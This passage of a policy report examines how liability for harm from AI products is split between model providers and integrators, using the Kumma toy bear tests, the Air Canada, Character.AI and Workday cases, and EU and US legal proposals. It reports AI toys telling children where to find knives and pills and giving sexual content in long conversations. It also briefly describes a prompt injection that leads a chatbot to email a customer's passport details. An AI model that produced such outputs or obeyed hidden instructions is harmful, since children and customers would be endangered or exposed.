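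Three years of demand have changed very little in how contracts treat harmful answers. Providers still disclaim accuracy, and the integrator still has to decide whether an answer is fit for use. Integrators may have pushed providers towards safer models by choosing suppliers with safety in mind, but there is no evidence of this in the contracts, and the models could equally have improved because of competition over quality or fear of regulation.

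The argument also assumes that integrators have a strong reason to ask. A judgment-proof integrator like the travel agency does not, and it cannot bargain when it buys at a published price per token. Demand from integrators is most likely to make model developers improve safety when the integrators are solvent, run their own tests and buy enough to negotiate. A large bank is more likely to meet those conditions than most of the thousands of companies that build on the same models.

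## Incidents and lawsuits with two companies in the chain

Standard contracts put most losses on the integrator, but the person harmed never signed them and can choose whom to blame. Incidents and lawsuits show whom people blame and which facts then matter. They don't reliably show how often AI products fail, because the public hears of a failure only if a tester, journalist or lawyer takes it up. They also can't show whether liability makes companies invest more in safety, because nobody knows what a company would have spent without the claim.

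Some of the best-known lawsuits involve only one company, so they don't help answer who should pay when there are two. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, which both trained the model and ran the product. A talking stuffed bear is a more relevant example because one company made the toy and another made the model it used to talk.

### A teddy bear with a choice of models

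Kumma is a $99 toy bear with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection, sold by the Singapore company FoloToy. In autumn 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner picked another model on a web page. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys, and tested all but one of the others, which could not keep a reliable internet connection. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the three tested toys' answers to researchers' questions about dangerous objects and adult topics, sometimes in conversations of up to an hour.

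| Toy and model | Dangerous objects | Adult topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma on GPT-4o | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Explained sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones |
| Kumma on Mistral Large | Explained step by step how to light a match | No result reported |
| Curio's Grok (no relation to xAI's model); exact model unclear | Refused most questions; said where to find plastic bags | Mostly kept to its limits |
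| Miko 3; exact model unclear | Refused most questions; said where to find plastic bags and matches | Could not sustain a long conversation |

The teddy bear Kumma used models from two providers, which are easy to confuse. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, attributes the advice on finding knives and pills to Mistral's model, but Murray and colleagues got it from GPT-4o. A parent suing over an injury would need to know which model gave the advice before deciding which provider to sue. Murray and colleagues' tests don't show which model was safer, because their report gives no set of questions put to both, and the toys often answered the same question differently on different tries.

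Judging by the other toys, FoloToy could have prevented much of this. Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its toy probably uses an OpenAI model too, but that toy stayed within much tighter limits. Miko 3 had a cruder protection in that it usually didn't retain one question by the time of the next, which made it dull to talk to but gave conversations little chance to drift. Kumma did retain earlier questions, had no age setting, and came from a company whose website did not claim robust safeguards.

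OpenAI could also have done more. It had acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safeguards can weaken in long conversations, where Kumma did worst. It barred children under 13 from ChatGPT but let toymakers put its models into products for much younger children, provided the toymakers kept minors safe. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives integrators tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers had to use those tools.

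The researchers were adults who raised the subject of sex themselves, and they conceded that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. They reported no injuries to children, so there was no loss to compensate. FoloToy lost sales, and OpenAI lost a customer.

### Off sale and back again

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only the Kumma bear, then stopped selling all its products and began a safety audit. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's policies (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*). FoloToy later described the audit as a full week of review and testing. By 27 November, the bear was on sale again at the old price.

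Reports from that week differ on which model the bear used. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on the page where owners choose a model, and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) reports that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both reports could be accurate if Coze was the default and GPT-5.1 an option, but FoloToy did not answer either outlet's questions.

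PIRG tested the bear again in December and found it "better behaved", a phrase that FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* quotes. FoloToy says it tightened the limits on topics and strengthened its rules on age-appropriate content. It made these changes in its own cloud system, so they could presumably reach bears already sold. FoloToy also seems to have changed the model at about the same time, and the retest can't separate the effects of the new model from those of the new rules and limits. If the rules and limits caused the improvement, an integrator made its product safer in a few weeks without needing a better model.

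In early 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, gives three possible explanations: FoloToy's claim was false, it had opened a new account under another name, or it was using one of the models whose weights OpenAI has published. OpenAI did not clarify which was correct. Any rule that makes providers pay for harm done by toys would work only if parents or their lawyers could find out whose model a toy contains.

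### What a suspension achieves

Cutting off access is the strongest sanction a provider has against an integrator, and the provider can do it without going to court. The threat is a stronger deterrent when the provider is harder to replace. Suppose a toymaker earns $2,000 a day and needs ten days to move to another provider, so a suspension costs it $20,000. If the chance of a suspension is 5% a year, the expected cost is $1,000 a year, and a content filter costing $10,000 a year is not worth buying just to avoid suspension. If no other provider would take the toymaker, and a suspension would destroy its $2 million business, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year and the filter would be well worth buying.

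These figures are invented, but FoloToy was closer to the first situation because its bear already worked with models from several companies. FoloToy now says that its toys do not rely on any single provider by default. This is sensible engineering, and it would also make another suspension less costly.

Switching providers can leave children no safer, because a suspended integrator will go to whichever provider accepts it, and that provider's model may be worse. The suspension still protects the first provider's reputation and may limit what that provider owes if the toy later hurts someone. Each provider therefore has a reason to suspend a troublesome customer even when that only moves the risk elsewhere.

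A suspension might also pressure the integrator to fix its product. The Kumma case is weak evidence for this, because FoloToy had already promised to withdraw the bear by the time it stopped all sales, and the bad publicity might have led to an audit even if OpenAI had done nothing. In its account, FoloToy calls the pause in sales a choice and does not mention the suspension.

Evading a ban also looks easy. When PIRG's researchers signed up as developers, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an e-mail address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. Some of those claims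 may be false, since a famous model's name helps sell a toy.

OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to help protect minors. Classifiers can catch an explicit conversation under any account name. They are less suited to catching an answer that would be harmless for an adult, such as how to light a match, unless the provider knows that a child is listening. At almost no cost, the provider could ask about a product's audience at sign-up and learn which accounts need stricter settings. A toymaker could lie, but it would then be harder to blame the provider. Providers would have more reason to ask if they had to pay for harm done by toys.

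Landymore also wonders whether OpenAI would ever cut off its partner Mattel, the maker of Barbie. The question may not arise soon, because OpenAI said the first Mattel products would not focus on children under 13, according to *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (Veltman, 2025). Still, suspension has weaknesses as a sanction for both small and large integrators. A provider can credibly threaten to suspend a small integrator because it can easily do without the fees, but the integrator can return under a new name. A large integrator can't return unnoticed, but its provider would lose a great deal by suspending it.

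### When the shop acts instead

A year after the Kumma tests, PIRG examined seven more AI toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda suggested ten places to look for knives. As with Kumma, the safeguards became less reliable as the conversations went on. Seven toys are too few to show whether the market has improved, but other companies were still selling toys with the same fault after the publicity about Kumma and FoloToy's suspension.

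More than 150 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay in late November 2026, and by early December Amazon had removed many of the AI toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and to meet additional safety and privacy requirements. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) says that eBay had not yet followed Amazon.

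A retailer's ban avoids the main weakness of a provider's suspension, because a toymaker cannot get around it by switching models. It also gives the toymaker a direct reason to prove that its product is safe, provided that Amazon's approval process tests for this. So far, the ban has also removed toys from Curio and Miko, whose products had behaved much better than Kumma in 2025. If Amazon removes good and bad toys alike, a toymaker gains nothing by adding safeguards. Amazon also cannot block toys that companies sell from their own websites, which is where PIRG bought Kumma.

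Sometimes nobody can identify the integrator. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, describes an AI plush toy for three-year-olds, whose maker nobody could identify, that answered a question about sex with a reply meant for someone at risk of self-harm. A law that held only the integrator liable would not deter this toy's maker, because an anonymous company has even less reason to fear a lawsuit than a poor one. An injured child's parents could seek compensation only from the shop or, if they could identify it, the model provider. Under residual liability, the provider would then bear the whole loss.

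### The airline that answered for its chatbot

Lawsuits show more clearly how courts divide responsibility, but none of the three below ended with a court ordering the provider of a hosted general-purpose model to pay for what another company's product did.

Moffatt v. Air Canada resembles the travel agency's €900 dispute. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's own policy page, which the chatbot linked to, said the discount could not be claimed after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

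Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the policy page, because he had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada could have avoided the dispute by having the chatbot show the official policy instead of its own summary.

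The case only partly fits the two-company pattern, because the decision names no supplier and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the software may have been much simpler than today's models. Moffatt did not need to know any of this, because he dealt with the airline, which had to pay him. If another company had caused the error, Air Canada would have had to seek the money from that company itself, and under the standard terms of today's model providers it would probably have failed.

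The ruling does not bind other courts, and C$812 is too small a sum to make an airline spend much on testing. The procedure may matter more than the sum, because Moffatt represented himself and got back the C$125 he paid in tribunal fees. The travel agency's customer might well use a similar tribunal to recover her €900, so cheap tribunals could make integrators pay for small errors that would never reach ordinary courts.

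### Google and the maker of Character.AI

Garcia v. Character Technologies tested a claim against Google as a company further up the chain. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on conversational AI at Google before starting the company. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. Google said it had no role in designing or managing the app.

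In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, which is liable for harm done by the finished product if the component was defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product. Conway found that Garcia's allegations, if true, would be enough to hold Google liable, but she did not decide whether they were true.

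In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury considered the question. The companies did not publish the terms, and outsiders don't know whether Google paid anything, or how much. Character Technologies had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. By then it faced several lawsuits and pressure from regulators, so it is impossible to say how much the Garcia case contributed to the decision.

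Character Technologies trained its own models and ran its own app, so it was both provider and integrator. Google was more like a backer that also supplied technology and computers. It could have made child safety a condition of its support, but it did not handle each answer before it reached the app, the way OpenAI did with Kumma.

The component doctrine could still apply to an ordinary model provider. A provider that sells the same model to everyone through an API could argue that it took no part in building any particular product. One that sends engineers to help a toymaker set age limits would find that harder to argue. If providers can avoid liability by not helping integrators, a cautious provider will not help, even when its help would be the cheapest way to prevent harm. A court could reduce this problem by treating a model with poor safeguards as a defective part, whether or not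 its provider had helped the integrator.

Product liability also depends on whether a harm was foreseeable and whether the company knew of the danger, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Behind the Curtain*. They expect company lawyers to press for less candour about risks, because public warnings can become evidence in court. OpenAI's statement that its safeguards weaken in long conversations is one such warning. It was useful to any toymaker that read it, but a parent suing OpenAI could also use it as evidence. PIRG's reports can help show what a company knew without depending on that company's honesty, since a provider that has answered PIRG's questions cannot easily say that it did not foresee harm from AI toys.

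### The vendor behind a hundred employers

In 2023 Derek Mobley filed a discrimination suit in California against Workday, which supplies software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. He did not sue any of the employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

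Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly let its software decide whom to reject, a task traditionally done by employers. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent, even if an employer used one to sort applicants. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. That group could be enormous, since Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period concerned. She did not find in either ruling that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

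Workday sells finished software for one purpose, so it is more like an integrator with business customers than like OpenAI. Judge Lin's reasoning would apply less easily to a general-purpose model provider, because the provider often doesn't know that a customer has given its model the task of rejecting applicants, and the customer writes the instructions the model follows. But a provider that marketed a ready-made hiring agent would be in much the same position as Workday.

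The case also shows why a victim might prefer to sue the supplier even when each customer made its own decision. An applicant who sued the employers would have to bring more than 100 cases, and a single rejection would prove very little in each one. An employer with a few dozen applicants for each job may never notice a bias, even if it requires a person to review rejections, but the same bias may be obvious across thousands of employers. Workday is therefore far better placed than its customers to look for it.

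## Legal proposals, compared by whom they charge

The judges in the Air Canada, Character.AI and Workday cases applied older doctrines to new software, and none had to divide a loss between a model provider and an integrator. Lawmakers and legal scholars have proposed rules that would make it clearer in advance who pays. The proposals differ mainly in whom the victim can claim compensation from, but also in whether the two companies can shift the cost afterwards by contract, which matters just as much for safety.

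### The EU lets the victim claim from either company

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes companies liable for harm that defective products cause people, even if the companies were careful. It counts software as a product. Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December that year.

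The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. A chatbot for school trips could therefore have to meet a higher safety standard than one for adults.

The travel agency sells its chatbot under its own name, so it counts as the manufacturer and is liable for the whole product, including the model. The model provider can be liable too, as the maker of a component. Components include intangible items and digital services that a product needs to work, which seems to fit a hosted model. But the provider is liable only if the model was defective and made the chatbot defective. It also has a defence if the defect came from the design of the agency's product.

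When both companies are liable, the victim can claim full compensation from either one. One customer lost $2 million after the chatbot wrongly told her that she needed no yellow-fever vaccination. If the agency had supplied the correct health rules and a court finds the model defective because it misstated them, she can collect the full $2 million from the provider, even though the agency has only $1.5 million. If the agency had supplied outdated rules and the model repeated them faithfully, she can probably claim only from the agency and will be left $500,000 short. Residual liability would make the provider cover that shortfall. The directive instead allows governments to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money.

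Several other provisions suit AI products well:

- An attacker's part in the harm does not reduce what the companies owe, so they remain exposed when a prompt injection succeeds. The victim's own fault can reduce it, which would cover a customer hurt by an answer she obtained with a jailbreak.
- A company that can still update its software remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale. A provider that hosts its model would therefore have to keep repairing it, although it can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.
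- A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.
- If no responsible company in the EU can be found, the shop must name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request, or pay. This could have helped the parents of a child hurt by the anonymous AI plush toy that the BBC tested.

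The directive compensates only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will owe nothing under these rules for money the agent loses. The customer who lost €900 because of a wrong answer about refunds would have to rely on her contract with the agency. The directive may not cover a leak of passport details either, because leaked data is neither destroyed nor corrupted, but EU data-protection law gives victims a separate claim.

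Even the vaccination case is uncertain. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided that a printed newspaper was not a defective product just because its health column contained harmful advice. The new directive's preamble similarly excludes information from the definition of a product. But the software that composes a chatbot's answers is a product, so a court could well treat a chatbot differently from a newspaper.

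The new liability could be heavy for small integrators, who answer for the whole product but have little influence over the model provider. Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive matters more than the AI Act to one-person businesses and small companies that build software. He is affected himself, as an Austrian communications specialist who builds his own tools with Anthropic's Claude Code and was about to start testing his first app for other users.

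According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law by late summer, while twelve other states had drafts. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) explains that Germany's new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone, although national courts must interpret existing law to match it as far as they can.

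The rules will also differ between countries that meet the deadline. Finland will not accept the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany mostly will. Finland and Sweden also plan to make it easier for victims to benefit from the presumptions, and Reed Smith expects courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

### What the companies can claim from each other

A company that has compensated the victim can seek money from the other liable companies under national law. No contract can limit what the companies owe the victim, but this rule does not cover claims between them. If the provider pays the $2 million, its indemnity may let it claim the agency's last $1.5 million. If the agency pays, the provider may invoke its liability cap of 12 months' fees. National contract law determines how far these clauses are enforceable.

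The directive specifically allows a contract clause in which an integrator agrees not to reclaim its losses from the maker of a defective software component, if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. Such a clause protects, for example, a start-up that supplies a speech-recognition tool. OpenAI and Google are too large to qualify, but the directive does not ban the liability limits in their contracts.

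The directive may do more to compensate people who are harmed than to prevent the harm, because a provider that can recover the compensation it pays from its customers has less reason to spend on safety. Reed Smith advises companies to review their indemnities and rights of recovery before the rules take effect, so some will probably rewrite these clauses.

### When the integrator becomes responsible for the model

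Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as its manufacturer. If product-safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. If it doesn't, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new danger or changes or increases an existing one.

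The agency is already the manufacturer of its chatbot, so this test mainly affects how easily the provider can defend itself. Suppose the agency fine-tunes the model on old transcripts and accidentally weakens its safeguards. A change is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service and hosts the result has probably consented, so it would struggle to argue that the defect arose after the model left its control. A provider that publishes its weights has a better argument, unless a court treats a licence to modify the model as consent.

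The directive also excuses a company that modifies a product if the defect relates to a part that its change did not affect. With a car, a company can usually tell whether new brakes affected the headlights. But fine-tuning may alter the weights that produce every answer, so both companies could find it hard to prove which part the change affected. Testing an unmodified copy, as Hacker and Holweg propose, would help.

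The EU's AI Act assigns regulatory duties to companies but doesn't determine who compensates victims. Under the Act, the agency is the provider of its chatbot because it puts the system on the market under its own name. It becomes the provider of the underlying general-purpose model only if it changes the model enough. The indicative threshold in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even above that threshold, the agency's duties as model provider cover only its modification.

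Few integrators will come near the one-third threshold. If a provider trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, an integrator that fine-tuned the entire model in the usual way would need about 5 trillion more to reach one third of the original computing. The agency's old transcripts might contain 10 million. This gap makes the test easy to apply, but the test is a poor guide to danger because experiments have shown that small amounts of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

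The Act has another test for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the agency adapted its travel chatbot to reject job applications, it would take on those duties, though the EU postponed them in 2026. Violating them could make the agency easier to sue, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

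### The liability law that the EU dropped

In 2022 the Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who claim that a company was at fault. It would have helped them obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would have made lawsuits easier to win without specifying how a provider and an integrator should share the cost.

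The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. European Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some of what it would have covered.

Members of Parliament disagree about whether that is enough. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, objects that fines punish companies without compensating anyone and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. Socialists and Greens want a new liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compares AI companies with phone charger makers, which have to pay for the damage when a charger explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replies that the AI Act already gives Europe a full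 rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari also worries that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones, according to Soares.

The charger comparison fits a chatbot that gives dangerous advice better than it fits one that loses a customer's money. Much of the harm from dangerous advice may already fall under the Product Liability Directive. The missing law would have mattered more for harm outside that directive, where a victim may have no contract with the model provider and must prove that the provider was careless.

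### A standard of care with a safe harbour

American software companies have long used licence terms to disclaim liability for flaws, much as model providers do now. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for a law that would make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and would stop those with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. A safe harbour would protect companies that developed and maintained their products securely.

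The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a software liability law that would put responsibility on whoever could best prevent harm. It expressly exempted open-source developers whose components others build into commercial products. Applied to AI, that exemption could favour a company that gives away its model's weights and leave the integrator to pay. The administration left office in January 2025 without getting the law passed, and it remains a proposal.

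The legal scholar Jim Dempsey worked out a version of it in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), which divides flaws into three classes. Companies would be liable for well-known flaws on a fixed list. For other design flaws, courts would ask whether the product was defective, as they do with physical goods. For flaws that are hard to detect, a company would avoid liability if it had followed a rigorous development process. Dempsey wrote about ordinary software, but the table applies his classes to the travel agency's chatbot.

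| Class of flaw | Example | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Well known and easy to avoid | The refund tool pays any amount the model writes, without a limit | The agency |
| Design flaw that requires judgement | The chatbot opens any web page and can send e-mail without approval | The agency, and perhaps the provider if its model is unreasonably easy to hijack |
| Hard to detect | A new jailbreak defeats a model that the provider tested thoroughly | Neither company, so the victim bears the loss |

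Prompt injection is difficult to place in this scheme. Programmers can usually remove a well-known flaw from ordinary software, but no provider can reliably eliminate prompt injection. A fixed rule against models that ever obey a hidden command would make every provider liable, while a safe harbour could excuse all of them. A more workable rule would target the surrounding software, for instance by requiring approval before a chatbot sends personal data to a new address. That rule would fall mostly on integrators.

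Companies would know what they have to do under a clear standard. This should reduce the excessive care that Shavell expects when companies can't predict how a court will judge them. A clear standard would also give a careful small integrator a defence it could afford to use, as long as the required process was not too expensive.

A safe harbour could lead companies to buy proof of good process instead of safety, as Anderson thought British banks did with their security hardware. If the required process becomes outdated, companies have little legal reason to do more than it requires. Because the safe harbour removes the victim's claim, the product's price will not include the cost of any harm the process fails to prevent.

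### Negligence, developed case by case

Courts could also develop a standard without waiting for legislators. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability among companies that develop and release general-purpose models. Most earlier legal scholarship on AI liability preferred other rules.

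Part of the argument for negligence over strict liability is that a provider can't charge for all the benefits its model gives society. A general-purpose model may help thousands of businesses and also help one criminal. Under strict liability, the provider pays for the crime but isn't paid for all of those benefits, so it might restrict the model too much. Under negligence, a court can consider the benefits when deciding which precautions were reasonable.

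American negligence law already applies to AI companies, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. A court could find a provider careless if it let a dangerous computer worm escape during a test, released a model that hacks bank accounts when someone asks it to make money, or failed to install reasonable safeguards against criminals. The last example is the least certain, because courts differ on when a company must pay for a crime someone else committed with its product.

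Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. One would let victims recover for economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. The other, a malfunction doctrine, would let a jury hear a case without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect.

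Suppose the travel chatbot e-mails a customer's passport details to a stranger after reading a hidden instruction. Normally the customer would have to show what the provider did wrong in training, but she can't observe the training. Under the malfunction doctrine, she could argue to a jury that a competent assistant would never have sent the details. This would ease a serious problem in negligence cases, where courts find it hard to judge how much training is reasonable. The provider might still answer that the agency should not have given the chatbot an e-mail tool, so the doctrine helps her get her claim to a jury but doesn't settle which company was careless.

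Ramakrishnan's main reservation is that many forms of liability can discourage providers from investigating new risks, because an investigation may create evidence that victims can use against them. This is particularly harmful because society depends on providers to discover many of the risks. Ramakrishnan therefore also wants regulation that empowers government bodies or neutral experts to check that companies investigate and reduce risks.

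van der Merwe and colleagues describe further limits. A victim may never find out that AI was involved, and it is harder to trace the cause when several companies took part. A lawsuit can take years and often ends in a settlement that creates no precedent. For a catastrophe, even a large provider could be judgment-proof. They see liability as a useful addition to safety regulation and a poor substitute for it.

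Even so, negligence was one of the few rules under which both companies invested in the passport example.

### Protection for providers

Some proposals would reduce providers' liability in return for other safety measures. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, the government would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit the companies that develop the most advanced models. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over harm its customers cause by misusing its models. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

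The case for the plan is that specialist private bodies could update their rules faster than a legislature and understand the technology better than a jury. Developers would also know in advance what they had to do. If a private body ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection. Without this threat, private bodies would have a reason to set lenient standards to attract developers.

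Suppose someone jailbreaks the travel chatbot to get help with a weapon and injures other people. Ball's plan would stop the victims from suing a certified provider over the misuse. They could still sue the criminal and perhaps the agency, but both may be unable to pay. The hosting provider can probably prevent such jailbreaks most cheaply, but the plan would remove a financial incentive for it to do so and rely on the auditors to replace that incentive.

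The loss from Ball's proposal depends on how strong an incentive liability gives providers to prevent such harms. The incentive is weaker for weapons, which could do far more damage than a provider can pay for, and stronger for smaller crimes. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge legislatures to be careful before letting compliance with regulation protect developers from lawsuits. Courts can adapt to a new danger before regulators have written a rule, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. The concern about influence also applies to a private body that depends on the industry it audits.

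The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers a narrower situation. It would give an AI developer immunity when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The developer would have to publish, and keep up to date, documents describing how the model works, what it should do, and where it is likely to fail. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill has not become law.

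In De Chiara and colleagues' game, a liable professional checked the AI properly, but the developer had no reason to invest in accuracy that the professional couldn't see. The RISE Act's disclosure duties could help, since a doctor who knows where a model fails can choose a better one. They would help less if the documents were vague or the doctor had no time to read them. A developer could also describe a mediocre model honestly and remain immune.

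The bill fits a professional who reviews each answer better than it fits an automated chatbot. It also leaves open questions about products that involve three parties. If a law firm uses a research tool that another company built on a provider's model, the lawyer remains responsible to the client, but whether the lawyer can recover losses from the company that built the tool depends on their contract and on who counts as the developer.

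### A bill that charges the provider first

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would let victims sue an AI developer for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect. For a defective design, the victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger.

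A deployer (a company that uses or operates an AI system) would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, as long as the developer was present and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could try to recover its costs.

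The bill thus makes the deployer pay when the developer can't be made to, whereas the form of residual liability that Hay and Spier recommend makes the manufacturer pay what the user can't. An agency that built its chatbot on a model from an insolvent company, or from a foreign company beyond the court's reach, could face the whole claim, so the bill gives integrators a reason to choose a provider that American victims can sue. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

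A modification is substantial only if the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it, and it changes what the system is for or how it works. Fine-tuning that a provider sells as a service would usually not qualify, because the provider has authorised it. If an integrator accidentally weakened the model's safeguards through such fine-tuning, the provider might still have to pay.

It is less clear whether the travel agency is a deployer. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system. The agency wrote the chatbot's software, chose its tools and gave it instructions, so it could be the developer of the finished chatbot while the provider is the developer of the model. The bill covers the relationship between a developer and a deployer in much more detail than the relationship between two developers, so its rules fit a hospital that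 buys a finished product better than an integrator that builds one.

The AI LEAD Act would interfere with today's contracts more than the EU directive does. A developer could not use its contract with a deployer to waive rights or unreasonably limit its liability under the Act. That might invalidate a clause capping the provider's liability at 12 months' fees when the agency seeks repayment of a $2 million claim. It is less clear whether the Act would bar an indemnity from the agency to the provider, because an indemnity shifts the cost without reducing what the victim can claim. If courts allowed such indemnities, providers could recover much of what the Act makes them pay from integrators that can afford it.

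In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin argues that lawsuits would force AI companies to design their products with safety in mind. The bill covers financial, reputational and emotional harm, so the customer who lost €900 would have a claim if she could sue in an American court.

The bill's main weakness for prevention is that a deployer that can leave the lawsuit has less reason to limit the chatbot's tools or review its actions. Similarly, the agency in the passport example dropped its cheap approval step when only the provider was liable.

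The AI LEAD Act would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. The National Law Review says this could raise concerns about fairness and due process. Making companies pay for earlier harm may be just, but it can't change the precautions they took at the time. PolicyRisk lists the bill as introduced.

### Hacking by AI agents

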